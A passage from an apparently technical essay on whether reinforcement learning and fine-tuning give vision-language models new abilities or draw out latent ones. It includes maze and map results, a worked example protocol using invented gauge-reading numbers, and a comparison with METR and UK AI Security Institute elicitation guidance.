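| 5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 63% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 22% |
| 7 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 6% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2% |

The untuned model scored zero on the five-step mazes, which is worse than chance, since random moves would have solved most of them. Something systematic must have kept it from producing the right sequences, perhaps a tendency to write paths of the wrong length. Shen and colleagues treat the zeros as decisive evidence that the solutions were absent, but training may have removed that tendency as well as teaching navigation.

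The results on longer paths are also weaker than they look. In 1,024 attempts, a guesser who never doubled back would solve 65% of the six-step mazes and 30% of the seven-step ones, more than the trained model did. In a single attempt, the trained model was roughly five times as likely to succeed as that guesser, so its training carried over slightly to longer paths.

Transfer to real maps is better evidence. The trained model's score improved on all nine kinds of map. On trail maps, for example, it fell from 2.29 to 1.47, where 1.0 means the shortest possible route. Supervised fine-tuning on the same mazes lowered the trail-map score only to 1.90. The reward may explain how the VLM got started on mazes it had never solved, since it gave partial credit for each correct step at the beginning of a path. Giving that credit requires knowing the right path in advance, which makes the training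 closer to teaching than an all-or-nothing reward would be.

Partial credit has also worked in language models. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model never solved certain programming tasks, and training with all-or-nothing rewards failed. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. It solved fewer than 1% of the tasks for about 450 steps but eventually solved nearly all of them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) sampled 1,024 answers per problem in an arithmetic puzzle and found that training taught a model when to use solution patterns that the researchers had kept out of training. Before training, the model had little or none of this skill.

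The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's starting point. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to the same partly trained language model both directly and after supervised fine-tuning. Applied directly, it raised scores on school mathematics whether the model had one attempt or 32. After supervised fine-tuning, it mainly helped the model solve problems more often that it could already solve sometimes.

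Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising the success rate of each step to 90% raises the rate for the whole solution to 35%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes apparently new abilities to this kind of improvement in the reliability of existing steps. The complete solution is new in practice, although the model could already do each step some of the time.

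*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before training starts, whether a model can produce complete solutions and, separately, whether it can do the individual steps. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training can amplify them. If it can do every step but never combines them, it still has to learn to combine them, and if it can't do the steps, it has to learn those. In tests on three small language models with artificial tasks, some models that had mastered every step still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps made large gains possible.

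For VLMs, the individual steps should include visual perception. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that overall scores could rise over successive training stages while separate measures of vision and reasoning did not rise consistently. In *BabyVision* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a VLM's score on basic visual tasks by 4.8 points, from 13.1%. It helped least with visual tracking, such as following a line, which the researchers think is because that process is hard to put into words.

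### A protocol for a VLM that fails a test

These tests are most useful together. Suppose a VLM correctly reads 12% of 400 photographs of pressure gauges. (All the numbers here are invented.) With blank images it scores 4%, because many gauges rest at zero. The evaluator uses 100 photographs to try things out, keeps the other 300 for the final test, then works through these steps.

| Step | Control | What a gain shows |
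|---|---|---|
| 1. Repair the scoring, answer format, token limit and image size | Make the same repairs with blank images | The model already had the ability, and the test hid it |
| 2. Try several written prompts and worked examples | Check that the prompts contain no answers; test on the 300 unused photographs | The ability was latent, unless the worked examples taught a simple rule |
| 3. Draw many answers per photograph | Draw as many with blank images; read some of the reasoning | The model can sometimes do the task |
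| 4. Test each part of the task separately | Supply the correct results of the other parts | Which part fails, or that only the combination fails |
| 5. Probe the encoder's vectors | Train the same probe on arbitrary labels | The vectors contain the detail, though the model may be unable to use it |
| 6. Fine-tune on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples with the encoder frozen | Train with blank images, and with arbitrary labels; test on unfamiliar gauges | A fast gain that transfers was probably latent; a slow, narrow one was probably taught |
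| 7. Train the encoder too, with more data | Use the controls from step 6; retest other abilities | The training probably taught the ability, if the earlier steps found no sign of it |

The steps that need few resources come first, and the weights stay fixed until step 6. The evaluator should write down an expected diagnosis before that step, as Qu recommends, so that the training result can't influence it.

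Suppose that enlarging the dial and asking for a description of the scale raise the score to 31%, while the blind score stays at 4%. The frozen model can then read at least about a quarter of the gauges. Suppose also that, with 200 attempts per photograph, it finds the right reading at least once for 60% of the photographs, but still does so for 45% when the images are blank. Most of that 60% then comes from guessing.

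Step 4 is more informative. The model reads the printed numbers almost perfectly and nearly always works out the reading when given the needle's position. But it locates the needle in only a third of the photographs. A probe can recover the needle's angle from the encoder's vectors, so that detail reaches the model.

Suppose fine-tuning the language model on 100 examples raises the score to 70%, and to 66% on makes of gauge that were not in the training data. Training with blank images leaves the score at 6%. As a final control, the evaluator assigns each needle position an arbitrary number, and the model learns almost none of this code from 100 examples. It is reasonable to conclude that the model already had nearly everything it needed and learned to use the needle's position. If it had instead needed 10,000 examples and improved only on familiar gauges, the training would probably have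 taught it a narrow skill. If it had learned the arbitrary code just as quickly, we could infer little from the speed of learning about whether the ability was new.

Fine-tuning often changes several things at once, so blank images and similar substitutes help identify which change improved the model. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) studied four methods that train VLMs to produce internal vectors as a kind of visual imagination before answering. For every model, replacing these vectors with at least one kind of uninformative filler kept accuracy within 2 points. One model scored 79% both with the real vectors and when retrained with empty placeholders, so the imagined pictures were not what had improved it.

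### How this compares with evaluators' guidance

Organisations that test for dangerous abilities have published guidance with some of the same steps. METR (2024), which evaluates how well AI models can act on their own, distinguishes "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Evaluators may fix spurious failures even during the final test. They should try to fix real failures on a separate set of development tasks, by training the model or improving the software around it, and then accept any that remain in the test.

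Step 1 of the protocol deals with spurious failures, and splitting the photographs into sets of 100 and 300 serves the same purpose as METR's development set. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that its method can overestimate a model's abilities if evaluators mistake a real failure for a spurious one. The blank-image controls reduce that risk for VLMs.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (undated) says researchers should establish a baseline, run a pilot study, check for leaked test data and report negative results. It lists elicitation methods such as better prompts, outside tools, choosing the best of several answers, and groups of models that criticise each other, but not fine-tuning, which *The Elicitation Game* recommends wherever possible.

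METR's example protocol (2024) targets risks from AI systems that act on their own, while the AI Security Institute also considers what attackers with different skills and computing resources could do with a model. For both purposes, it matters little whether 100 examples uncovered a dangerous ability or taught it, because either way the model can use the ability after so little training. The distinction matters more to developers deciding what to change in a model and to anyone trying to predict how much training the next ability will take.
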